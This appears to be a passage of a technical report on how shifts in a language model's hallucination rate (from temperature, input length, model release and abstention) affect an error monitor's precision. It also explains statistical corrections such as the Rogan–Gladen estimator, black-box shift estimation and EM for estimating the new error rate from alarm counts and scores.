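Of the 26 models that Roig tested on inputs of both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 were less accurate on the longer inputs, and the median change was a loss of 10.4 points. Qwen3 Next 80B held up best over the full range, with an error rate of 6% at 32,000 tokens and 17% at 200,000. GLM 4.6's error rate rose from 7% at 32,000 tokens to 14% at 128,000 and 62% at 200,000. Even with the result at 128,000 tokens, an operator who had calibrated a monitor for GLM 4.6 on short documents would have had little warning of the jump at 200,000.

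### Successive releases

Newer models often make fewer errors. On *HalluHard*, the average hallucination rate without extended reasoning was 71.8% for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, released that December. In programming, the rate fell from 50.3% to 36.8%. Turning reasoning on can reduce errors more than upgrading the model. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high.

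But an update can also make a model worse. Roig's tests include several successive releases, and the next table gives the share of questions about absent facts for which each model made up an answer, at whichever temperature suited it best:

| Model | Input of 32,000 tokens | Input of 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 46.7% |
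| DeepSeek V3 | 26.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 57.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B, 2507 revision | 25.3% | 26.0% |

GLM 4.7 fabricated more than GLM 4.6 on short inputs and less on very long ones. Operators therefore can't rely on one benchmark figure for a new release to predict even whether fabrication will rise or fall in their own setting.

An update may also change the effect of temperature. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in their later training. La Rosa found that Hermes-3 lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while Llama-3.1 lost 38.

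### When the model declines to answer

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or abstain, meaning that it declines to answer. Abstaining changes the number of wrong answers without changing what the model knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts about named entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave the same share of responses that matched the entity in question, 38.8%. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on most of the questions it might have got wrong by guessing, or about 31% of the total, and Gemma-2-9B on only about 3%. There are at least four ways to turn those results into an error rate:

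| What counts as the error rate | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except a correct answer, out of all questions | 61% | 61% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 30% | 59% |
| Wrong answers, out of answers given | 44% | 60% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 49% | 96% |

The right base rate depends on which outputs the monitor scores. If it scores every output and abstentions count as acceptable, the base rate for Llama-3.1-8B is 30%. If abstentions bypass the monitor, the base rate is 44%. The example monitor (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) would have a precision of 0.63 at the 30% base rate and 0.76 at 44%.

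Some benchmarks publish a figure close to the last row, which is not a base rate for either arrangement. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual recall, defines the hallucination rate as the proportion of wrong guesses when the model does not know the answer. By this definition, a model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrongly on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, though only 10% of its outputs are wrong. To get a base rate from such a benchmark, operators also need the model's accuracy.

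*KARL* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that teaches a model to decline questions beyond its knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it cut the hallucination rate by 38.6% for Llama 3.1 and by 20.3% for Qwen2.5, and slightly improved accuracy. Training that rewarded only correct answers had the opposite effect and almost eliminated abstention. Either kind of update would change the base rate of hallucinations for a monitor, even if the model's knowledge hardly changed.

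The type of question also affects how often a model abstains. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline when asked about artworks and papers that don't exist than about obscure real ones. They suggest that a model has seen traces of the obscure items in training, which encourages it to guess. Any specific answer about something that doesn't exist is wrong, so if abstentions bypass the monitor, the base rate of errors among the answers it checks on those questions is 100%, however rarely the model answers.

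### What these changes do to precision

The final table applies the precision formula to the example monitor, assuming that the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same. The table's first row combines the accuracy of the median model in Roig's ranking with the typical gap of 2 points. The figures from *HalluHard* count claims, except for programming, where they count responses. The web-search row averages both kinds.

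| Cause | Case | Error rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 0 to 1 | Median model, questions about documents (Roig) | 21% → 23% | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| Temperature, 0.7 to 1.3 | Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics, unfinished outputs included (La Rosa) | 26% → 57% | 0.58 → 0.84 |
| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, legal to medical (Fan and colleagues) | 45% → 86% | 0.77 → 0.96 |
| Question type | Qwen3 14B, one document to several (Roig) | 17% → 56% | 0.45 → 0.84 |
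| Web search | Claude Opus 4.5, off to on (Fan and colleagues) | 60% → 30% | 0.86 → 0.63 |
| Input length, 32,000 to 200,000 tokens | Qwen3 Next 80B (Roig) | 6% → 17% | 0.20 → 0.45 |
| Input length, 32,000 to 200,000 tokens | GLM 4.6 (Roig) | 7% → 62% | 0.23 → 0.87 |
| Release | GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, programming (Fan and colleagues) | 50% → 37% | 0.80 → 0.70 |
| Release | GLM 4.5 to GLM 4.7, short inputs (Roig) | 3% → 14% | 0.11 → 0.39 |

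The same change in the error rate changes precision more when errors are rare. For this monitor, the slope of precision against the base rate $\pi$ is $4/(1+3\pi)^2$. One extra percentage point of errors adds almost 4 points of precision when the base rate is near zero, but only 0.64 points when it is 0.50. So an 11-point rise in the error rate between two GLM releases changes precision more than the 41-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5's error rates on legal and medical claims.

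## Estimating the new error rate from alarm counts

An operator without labels can't measure the new base rate directly, but can estimate it by counting alarms. If the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates have not changed, the operator can calculate the share of outputs that are wrong from the share that the monitor flags.

### Why the alarm rate is a biased estimate

At a base rate of 0.25, the example monitor (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) flags 350 of 1,000 answers. An operator who reads the 350 alarms as 350 errors will report an error rate of 35% instead of 25%. In general, the alarm rate $a$ is

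$$a = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$$

Collecting more outputs doesn't help, because the alarm rate converges to 35%. This monitor's alarm rate ranges from 20%, when every answer is correct, to 80%, when every answer is wrong, so it overstates low error rates and understates high ones. It matches the true error rate only when false alarms and misses cancel, which happens at an error rate of $\text{FPR}/(\text{FPR}+1-\text{TPR})$, or 50% here.

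The same thing happens when a language model grades answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Such a judge overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%.

Some researchers have proposed training classifiers for counting, so that the number of alarms matches the number of errors on the training data. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, found that this works in principle, provided that the base rate is the same or nearly the same in the new data as in the old, but an operator who could rely on that would have little need to estimate the new error rate.

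### Correcting the count

The equation for the alarm rate has only one unknown, $\pi$. Solving for it gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{a-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

In the example, the estimated error rate is (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25. The monitor would flag 20% of answers even if all of them were correct. The other 15 percentage points of the alarm rate come from wrong answers, each of which raises an average of 0.6 more alarms than a correct answer.

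Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it by the same algebra. The formula is called adjusted classify-and-count in quantification, the branch of machine learning that estimates how common a class is without needing to classify each item correctly. Tasche traces the problem back at least to work by Gart and Buck in 1966.

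The denominator, TPR − FPR, is a standard measure of a test's quality called Youden's J. With J at 0.6, an error of one percentage point in the alarm rate becomes an error of 1.7 points in the base rate.

Other ways of using the old labels fail when the base rate changes. In the source, 80% of alarms and 20% of unflagged answers were wrong. Applying those shares to the new counts gives 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.41, which is further from the truth than the raw alarm rate of 0.35, because precision has changed. Prediction-powered inference, a popular method for combining a few labels with many automatic judgements, adds the average gap between labels and alarms in the source to the new alarm rate. That gap is zero, so the estimate stays at 0.35. Lee and colleagues simulated this situation by holding accuracy at 50% in the new data while varying it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data. Of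 the five estimators they compared, only the one built on the true-positive and false-positive rates remained unbiased.

### Black-box shift estimation

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) extended the correction to any number of classes and proved how quickly its error shrinks with more data. Their method, black-box shift estimation (BBSE), uses only a classifier's outputs, so it works on any monitor, regardless of the monitor's inputs.

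Let $y$ be the true class of an output and $\hat y$ the monitor's verdict, and write $p$ for probabilities in the source and $q$ for those in the target. The share of target outputs that get a given verdict is a sum over the true classes:

$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y q(\hat y\mid y)\,q(y)$$

Label shift leaves the inputs within each class unchanged, and the monitor is a fixed function of its input, so $p(\hat y\mid y)$ can replace $q(\hat y\mid y)$. Since $p(\hat y\mid y) = p(\hat y,y)/p(y)$, the equation becomes

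$$q(\hat y) = \sum_y p(\hat y,y)\,w(y), \qquad w(y)=\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

The left side comes from counting verdicts on unlabelled target outputs, and the joint probabilities $p(\hat y,y)$ come from labelled source data. Only the class weights $w$ are unknown, and they satisfy a linear system with one equation for each possible verdict.

In the source, where half the answers were wrong, 40% of all answers were wrong and flagged, 10% were correct and flagged, 10% were wrong and unflagged, and 40% were correct and unflagged. In the target it flags 35% of answers:

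$$\begin{pmatrix}0.40 & 0.10\\ 0.10 & 0.40\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_{\text{wrong}}\\ w_{\text{correct}}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.35\\ 0.65\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the first row by 4 and subtracting the second leaves $1.5\,w_{\text{wrong}} = 0.75$, so $w_{\text{wrong}} = 0.5$. The first row then gives $w_{\text{correct}} = 1.5$. Wrong answers are therefore half as common as before, and correct answers are 1.5 times as common. Multiplying each weight by the class's old share of 0.5 gives new base rates of 0.25 for wrong answers and 0.75 for correct ones.

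With two classes, the matrix form is equivalent to the corrected count, since dividing each column of the matrix by its total gives the true-positive and false-positive rates. It is useful when there are more classes, for instance if an operator wants separate rates for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. The ratio of the two weights, 1/3, is also the factor $r$ that corrects the odds of each score. Lipton and colleagues instead used the weights to retrain the classifier, which here would mean counting each wrong answer 0.5 times and each correct one 1.5 times.

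BBSE can also use average scores instead of verdicts, and the scores don't have to be calibrated. The overconfident monitor B scores every answer either 0.99 or 0.60, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flags everything, and its alarm count doesn't change with the base rate. But in the source its scores average 0.912 on wrong answers and 0.678 on correct ones. If they average 0.7365 in the target, the base rate is (0.7365 − 0.678) / (0.912 − 0.678), which is again 0.25.

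### What the method assumes

The main assumption is label shift, but the calculation needs only part of it. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, note that the inputs may change as long as the classifier's outputs within each class keep the same distribution. Alarm counts can't confirm that these distributions have stayed the same. An alarm rate of 0.35 fits a base rate of 0.25 at the old operating point, but it fits a base rate of 0.50 equally well if the true-positive rate has fallen to 0.6 and the false-positive rate to 0.1.

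Every class in the target must also occur in the source. A developer who calibrated a monitor only on correct answers would have no true-positive rate to put into the formula.

Finally, the matrix must be invertible, which for two classes means that TPR and FPR must differ. Developers can check this on source labels, but the check may be inconclusive if the monitor is weak. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured Youden's J (TPR − FPR) for language models grading answers to MMLU-Pro. When Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers, J was 0.40 for mathematics and 0.09 for biology, where the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to 0.25. If the sign of J is uncertain, developers can't tell whether more alarms mean more errors or fewer. Fiedler recommends checking J before trusting any corrected estimate.

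### Testing whether anything has changed

If all three assumptions hold, the base rate has changed if and only if the distribution of the monitor's verdicts has changed. An operator can therefore test for a shift by comparing alarm rates. With 1,000 outputs from each setting, a fall in the alarm rate from 0.50 to 0.35 is far larger than chance would explain. Small shifts take much more data to detect, because the alarm rate changes less than the base rate does. A fall in the base rate from 0.50 to 0.45 lowers the example monitor's alarm rate by only 3 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the 5% significance level, the operator needs about 4,300 outputs from each setting, compared with about 1,600 if the labels were visible.

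Lipton and colleagues tried the test on images of handwritten digits after removing some of the fives from the source data. The test detected the change more reliably than a test on the raw images and nearly as well as a direct comparison of the true labels.

A change in the alarm rate shows that the outputs have changed in some way, but the base rate may be the same. A steady alarm rate is also only weak evidence that the base rate is unchanged, since a change in the operating point can offset a change in the base rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting a classifier only after the test has found a shift, because a correction based on noise can do harm. They also point out that an operator who estimates from recent data has to choose a window. A longer window contains more outputs, but some will be out of date.

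### Error bounds and the regularised version

Lipton and colleagues proved a bound on the squared error of the weights. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion as the numbers of labelled source outputs and unlabelled target outputs increase, and it grows with the size of the shift. It is also inversely proportional to the square of the matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to being uninvertible. For the example monitor, this value is 0.3, or half of J. A monitor with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45 has a value of 0.05, which makes the bound 36 times as large.

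The guarantee starts only above a minimum number of source labels, and for the example monitor the formula puts that at about 8,000. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, object that with fewer labels the estimated matrix can happen to be almost uninvertible, and the weights can then be arbitrarily wrong. Their version takes no shift as the default. It estimates the departure of the weights from 1, written $\theta = w - 1$, by minimising

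$$\|\hat C\theta-\hat b\|_2+\Delta\,\|\theta\|_2$$

Here $\hat C$ is the estimated matrix, $\hat b$ is the change in the verdict rates from source to target, and $\Delta$ is an upper limit on the error in $\hat C$. With the example's matrix, the penalty leaves plain BBSE's estimated shift unchanged if $\Delta$ is below 0.3 and sets it to zero if $\Delta$ is above 0.3.

A second step multiplies $\theta$ by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the example's weights become 0.75 and 1.25, and the estimated base rate is 0.375, halfway between the old one and the plain estimate. As a rule of thumb, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues apply no correction until there are enough target outputs, and the full correction after that. With 1,000 source labels and a shift as large as in the example, the rule requires about 28 target outputs from the example monitor and about 5,900 from the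 one with rates of 0.55 and 0.45, leaving out logarithmic terms.

In their experiments on images, with large target samples and large shifts, the error in the weights was about a tenth of that of earlier methods. With small target samples, a partial correction produced more accurate classifiers than a full correction or none. *RLSbench* (2023), which evaluates ways of adapting classifiers to new data, uses the regularised version as its default estimator of the new class shares. However, regularisation pulls the estimate towards the old base rate, so a monitor's operator may see only part of a large change in the error rate.

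### How wide the interval is

The corrected estimate inherits sampling error from the alarm rate and from both measured rates. For $n$ unlabelled target outputs, and $m_w$ wrong and $m_c$ correct labelled source outputs, its variance is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{\hat\pi^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_w}+\frac{(1-\hat\pi)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_c}\right]$$

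As TPR approaches FPR, the factor in front grows without limit. The next table gives 95% intervals for four monitors when the true base rate is 0.25 and the developer has labelled 500 wrong and 500 correct source answers. The last column shows roughly how many target answers a person would have to check to match the width of the interval in the third column.

| TPR / FPR | Alarm rate | Interval, 1,000 target outputs | Interval, unlimited target outputs | Equivalent hand checks |
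|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.275 | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 590 |
| 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.350 | 0.18 to 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 160 |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.02 to 0.48 | 0.08 to 0.42 | 14 |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.475 | 0 to 0.71 | 0 to 0.59 | 3 |

The example monitor's estimate is good enough to show that the base rate has fallen from 0.50. The weakest monitor's estimate is useless, and more unlabelled data hardly improves it because the monitor's true-positive and false-positive rates remain uncertain. Lee and colleagues worked out when it is better to use a fixed number of labels to measure the judge than to check target outputs directly. For a monitor that is equally accurate on both classes, this requires J to be above about 0.71, which the example monitor doesn't reach. However, one set of source labels can serve many target settings.

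When errors are rare, labels on correct answers matter more, since most alarms are false and the false-positive rate contributes most of the error in the estimate. At a base rate of 0.25, the best split for the example monitor is three labelled correct answers for every labelled wrong one. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten answers of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

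Intervals that treat the true-positive and false-positive rates as known are too narrow. With only 25 labelled answers of each kind, the example monitor's interval runs from 0.04 to 0.46, but ignoring the uncertainty in the two rates gives 0.20 to 0.30. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* lists several common methods that ignore this uncertainty. It adds that Rogan and Gladen's own interval allows for it but performs poorly because it uses a normal approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later method that adds a few imaginary observations to each count before applying the variance formula. In simulations with 200 labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected count almost never did, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel.

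The threshold used for counting need not be the one that triggers alarms, and the threshold with the largest J does not always give the narrowest interval. One example is the monitor with normally distributed scores from the comparison of thresholds, again with 1,000 labels and 1,000 target outputs, and a base rate of 0.05. At its usual threshold, where J is 0.6, the margin of error is 7.1 points. A stricter threshold with an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.52 has a J of only 0.47, but it lowers the margin to 5.2 points because false alarms add much less noise.

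Researchers disagree about how much a classifier's accuracy matters for counting. George Forman argued in 2008 that a much less accurate classifier can still yield reasonably precise estimates. Others have held that good classification is essential. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, compared scores with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.96 in simulations, and the more accurate scores gave shorter intervals. The plain adjusted count, which reduces every score to an alarm or no alarm, gave the longest intervals of all the methods tested, including those that use the scores themselves.

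### Bayesian estimates

The formula can produce impossible values. If the example monitor flags 180 of 1,000 answers, the estimated base rate is (0.18 − 0.20) / 0.6, or about −0.03. An operator can round this up to zero, but a few per cent of the answers may well be wrong.

Ziegler and Czyż avoid the problem by treating the base rate, TPR and FPR as unknowns with probability distributions. For a two-class monitor, their model needs only the numbers of alarms on wrong source answers, correct source answers and target outputs. Each count follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of an alarm on a target output is $\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$. The operator chooses a prior distribution for each unknown, and a sampling algorithm finds which combinations of values fit the counts. With uniform priors and 500 source labels of each kind, 180 alarms would imply about a 95% probability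 that the base rate is below roughly 0.05.

This method never inverts the matrix, so the calculation does not fail when the monitor is useless. The distribution for the base rate then stays close to the prior, and the operator can see that the alarms contained little information. The operator can also put outside knowledge into the prior, such as the error rates of similar models on similar tasks.

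Ziegler and Czyż tested the Bayesian method with five classes, 1,000 labelled examples and up to 10,000 unlabelled ones. When they varied the size of the shift, its point estimates were about as accurate as BBSE's, while plain counting did badly under large shifts. The Bayesian method did better when the classifier had fewer possible outputs than there were classes, because it could still learn about the classes the classifier told apart. For a monitor with two classes and two verdicts, its main benefit is an interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty in the estimate.

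### Language models as judges

In most recent uses of the correction on language models, a second model grades the outputs. These judge models make the same two kinds of error as a probe, and many have a low J.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (January 2026) compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with several alternatives. Their real data were human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a random tenth of the votes, 40 to 50 per pair of models, to measure each judge. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46. The correction's 90% intervals were on average 0.76 to 0.96 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tuned form of prediction-powered inference and two related methods gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide that were still reliable. In simulations with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, the correction's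 intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the best methods.

These results are a strong argument against the correction when the labels come from the same population as the unlabelled outputs. Chen and colleagues assume this and leave label shift for future work. An operator whose labels come only from the source can't use the narrower intervals, because they would be centred on the wrong value. In the running example, the tuned method would estimate 0.41 when the true base rate is 0.25.

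Having very few labels can make the correction unusable even when the judge is good. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models for recommendations and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether each recommended item existed in a catalogue. A person checked 201 of the items. For Amazon toys, the hallucination rates based on the judge's decisions ranged from 49.3% to 61.0% before correction and from 44.4% to 65.4% after. For MovieLens films, three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

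Ravikumar puts this down to having only three labelled films that were not in the catalogue. The published figures suggest that the false-positive rate (FPR) also contributed. They imply that the person found 40 films that were in the catalogue and that the judge had wrongly flagged one, an FPR of 2.5%. The four models' raw hallucination rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, so subtracting 2.5% makes three of them negative. One wrong flag in 40 is compatible with a true FPR from about 0.1% to 13%. When hallucinations are this rare, a developer needs hundreds of labelled correct answers before the correction can improve on the raw count.

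Ravikumar chose the judge whose count was closest to the person's, rather than the one with the highest F1. That is sensible for someone who will report raw counts, but the gap may not stay small in another setting. The figures for the toys imply a TPR of about 0.80 and an FPR of 0.24, close to those of the example monitor. The judge's count was almost right because just over half of the labelled toys were hallucinated, and near that base rate such a judge's false alarms offset its misses. At a base rate of 0.10, a judge with the same TPR and FPR would flag 30% of items.

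In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared the automatic quality gate of a food and drink ordering system with human review of 100 test conversations. The gate flagged none of them, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With an alarm rate of zero, the formula cannot give an estimate above zero for any monitor that is better than chance, so it could not have corrected for the missed defects.

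The cause was how the developers had connected the gate. It responded only to crashes and failed fixed checks, and did not use the quality scores from the language model that judged each conversation. Its TPR and FPR for quality defects were therefore both zero, which makes the formula 0/0. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate still flagged none. Counting the notes would have given an alarm rate that could be corrected once someone had measured how often the notes were right.

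Zhang and colleagues also consider a gate that has a TPR of 0.2 and flags 10% of conversations. The corrected defect rate is 50% if the gate never raises a false alarm and 33% if its FPR is 5%. They present these figures only as a rough illustration, because they had not measured the FPR and had calculated the TPR by counting recurring defect patterns rather than individual turns.

An absence of alarms from the example monitor would be easier to interpret. The monitor should flag about 20 in 100 answers even if every answer is correct, so no alarms would mean that its false-positive rate had changed and the old calibration no longer applied.

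## Estimating the new error rate from the scores themselves

The corrected count does not use the size of each score, so an answer that scores 0.99 and one that scores 0.51 each count as one alarm. Saerens and colleagues published a method in 2002 that uses the scores directly to estimate a new base rate and a corrected probability for every output. The method is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimating an unknown quantity when part of the data, here the labels, is missing.

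### Correcting and averaging in turn

To correct a score, the operator needs the new base rate. To get the new base rate, the operator could average the corrected scores, since the average of correct probabilities equals the share of outputs that are wrong. EM breaks this circle by starting from a guess, the source base rate $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and alternating between the two calculations. With $\pi$ as the current estimate and $s_k$ as the score of output $k$, the first step applies the odds correction to every score:

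$$p_k = \frac{\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,s_k}{\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,s_k+\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}\,(1-s_k)}$$

The second step replaces $\pi$ with the average of the $p_k$. The operator repeats both steps until $\pi$ stops changing, always correcting the original scores rather than the corrected scores from the previous round.

Suppose the example monitor scores 100 outputs in the new setting, 35 at 0.8 and 65 at 0.2. The source base rate was 0.5.

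| Round | Base rate used | 0.8 becomes | 0.2 becomes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Limit | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

An operator who trusted the old scores would estimate an error rate of 0.41, the first average. After 15 rounds, the estimate is within 0.001 of 0.25. At that point the 35 high scores account for 20 expected errors and the 65 low scores for 5, for a total of 25 in 100. The corrected count also gave 0.25.

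Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, point out that this agreement between the base rate and the average score is necessary for calibration but not sufficient. If EM converges to a base rate of 0.25, the corrected scores average 0.25 whether or not a quarter of the answers are wrong. They also note that EM works only on a whole batch. An operator can't run it on a single answer, but can use a base rate estimated from recent outputs to correct the next one.

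### Why EM finds the most likely base rate

Under label shift, the scores in the target are a mixture of the scores of wrong answers and those of correct ones, in the proportions $\pi$ and $1-\pi$. The likelihood of a base rate is the probability density that this mixture gives to the scores the operator actually observed. Computing it seems to require the two score distributions, $f_1$ and $f_0$. But if the scores are correct probabilities in the source, Bayes' rule makes $f_1(s)$ proportional to $s/\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $f_0(s)$ proportional to $(1-s)/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})$, with the same factor in both. The log-likelihood is then

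$$\ell(\pi) = \text{constant} + \sum_k \log\left[\pi\,\frac{s_k}{\pi_{\text{old}}} + (1-\pi)\,\frac{1-s_k}{1-\pi_{\text{old}}}\right]$$

For the 100 outputs in the example this is $35\log(0.4+1.2\pi)+65\log(1.6-1.2\pi)$ plus the constant, and its slope is zero at $\pi = 0.25$.

In general, the slope at any $\pi$ between 0 and 1 is

$$\ell'(\pi) = \frac{N\,(\bar p-\pi)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average corrected score. If the average is above the current base rate, a higher base rate is more likely, and EM moves to a higher one. It stops when the two are equal, which is where the slope is zero.

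Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might get stuck at a local maximum. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. An operator could therefore use any standard optimiser instead of EM and get the same answer.

The likelihood also provides a test of whether the base rate has changed. Saerens and colleagues take twice the difference between the log-likelihood at the new estimate and at the old base rate. With two classes and a large sample, this figure exceeds 6.6 only 1% of the time if the base rate has not changed. In the example it is 9.1, so 100 outputs are enough to detect a fall from 0.50 to 0.25, provided that label shift holds and the scores are calibrated.

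Saerens and colleagues tried the method in their neural-network simulation, with ten runs at each of nine base rates and 1,000 cases in each test set. The test for a change in base rate detected one in all ten runs at every rate except 50%, where the rate had not changed and the test raised no false alarm. When the true base rate was 10%, EM's average estimate was 14.7%, compared with 18.1% from the confusion matrix. At 90%, the two estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. The comparison may favour EM, because Saerens and colleagues measured the confusion matrix on the network's own training cases, where a network usually looks more accurate than it is.

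### What the scores add to the count

EM and the corrected count agree in the example because the monitor gives only two scores, so the alarm rate contains all the information in the scores. The two estimates can still differ when the corrected count falls below zero, since EM's estimate is never negative.

With a full range of scores, EM can use the difference between a confident alarm and a marginal one. Tasche (2021), in *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift*, shows how much this is worth. For $n$ target outputs, the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is approximately

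$$\frac{\pi^2(1-\pi)^2}{n\,\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the correct probabilities across the target outputs. In large samples no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. Reducing scores to verdicts can only make the probabilities less spread out, and so the estimate noisier.

How much EM improves on the corrected count depends on the base rate. If the developer of the earlier monitor with normally distributed scores knows both of its source distributions exactly, then with 1,000 target outputs and a base rate of 0.25, the 95% margin of error is 4.2 percentage points for EM and 4.9 for the corrected count at the usual threshold. At a base rate of 0.05, the margins are 2.9 and 4.3 points. The stricter threshold from the earlier comparison reduces the corrected count's 4.3 to 3.5, but EM's margin is still smaller, and EM doesn't require the operator to choose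 a threshold.

Like the corrected count, EM needs a monitor that separates right answers from wrong ones. In Tasche's calculations with 100 outputs and a base rate of 0.2, the standard deviation of the best estimate rises from 0.05 at an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.10 at 0.76 and 0.40 at 0.57. These figures assume unlimited labelled source data, so real estimates are less certain.

### What biased scores do to the estimate

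The corrected count requires only that the operating point stays the same. EM also requires the scores to be correct probabilities on the source data, and a modest error in them can make the estimate badly wrong.

A common error is a wrong constant term in the probe's formula, which can happen when the developer trains the probe on answers with a different error rate. This multiplies the odds of every score by the same number. The next table shows the effect in the example when the odds are twice or half their correct value and the operator enters a source base rate of 0.5, counted from the source labels.

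| Odds of every score | The two scores | EM on the source (truth 0.50) | EM on the target (truth 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Doubled | 0.89 and 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Halved | 0.67 and 0.11 | 0.07 | 0 |

With the odds doubled, the operator would conclude that errors had become more common when they had halved. EM gives the wrong error rate even on the source data, where nothing has changed. The corrected count with a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.25 in all three cases, because the same answers raise alarms. EM does even worse with the overconfident monitor B, whose two scores are 0.99 and 0.60. Both scores are above the source base rate of 0.5, so each one pushes the estimate upwards, and EM estimates an error rate of 100% whatever the data.

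Developers can repair a wrong constant term with labelled source data. Platt scaling replaces each score's log-odds $z$ with $az+b$, with $a$ and $b$ fitted to the labels. In the table, the fit would give $a=1$ and $b=\pm\log 2$, which restores the correct scores. Temperature scaling, a popular simpler method, fits only $a$, so it can make scores more or less extreme but can't shift them all in one direction. (This temperature is unrelated to a language model's sampling temperature.) When the odds are doubled, temperature scaling would change the scores to 0.85 and 0.36 and raise EM's estimate for the target from 0.61 to 0.65.

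### Bias-corrected calibration

Alexandari and colleagues extended this repair to any number of classes. Their bias-corrected temperature scaling fits one temperature for all classes and a separate constant for each. With two classes, it is the same as Platt scaling. They calibrated image classifiers this way on held-out source data, ran EM on the calibrated probabilities, and compared the results with those from BBSE and its regularised version.

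The table gives the median, over 100 trials, of the mean squared error of the class weights. The BBSE results are for the versions that use average scores instead of verdicts. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The retinopathy data are photographs of eyes with five grades of disease, and 73% of the eyes in the source data were healthy.

| Data and shift | Calibration | EM | BBSE | Regularised BBSE |
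|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, extreme shift | None | 0.0080 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| | Temperature only | 0.0069 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| | Bias-corrected | 0.0002 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| Retinopathy, 50% healthy | None | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.92 |
| | Bias-corrected | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.87 |
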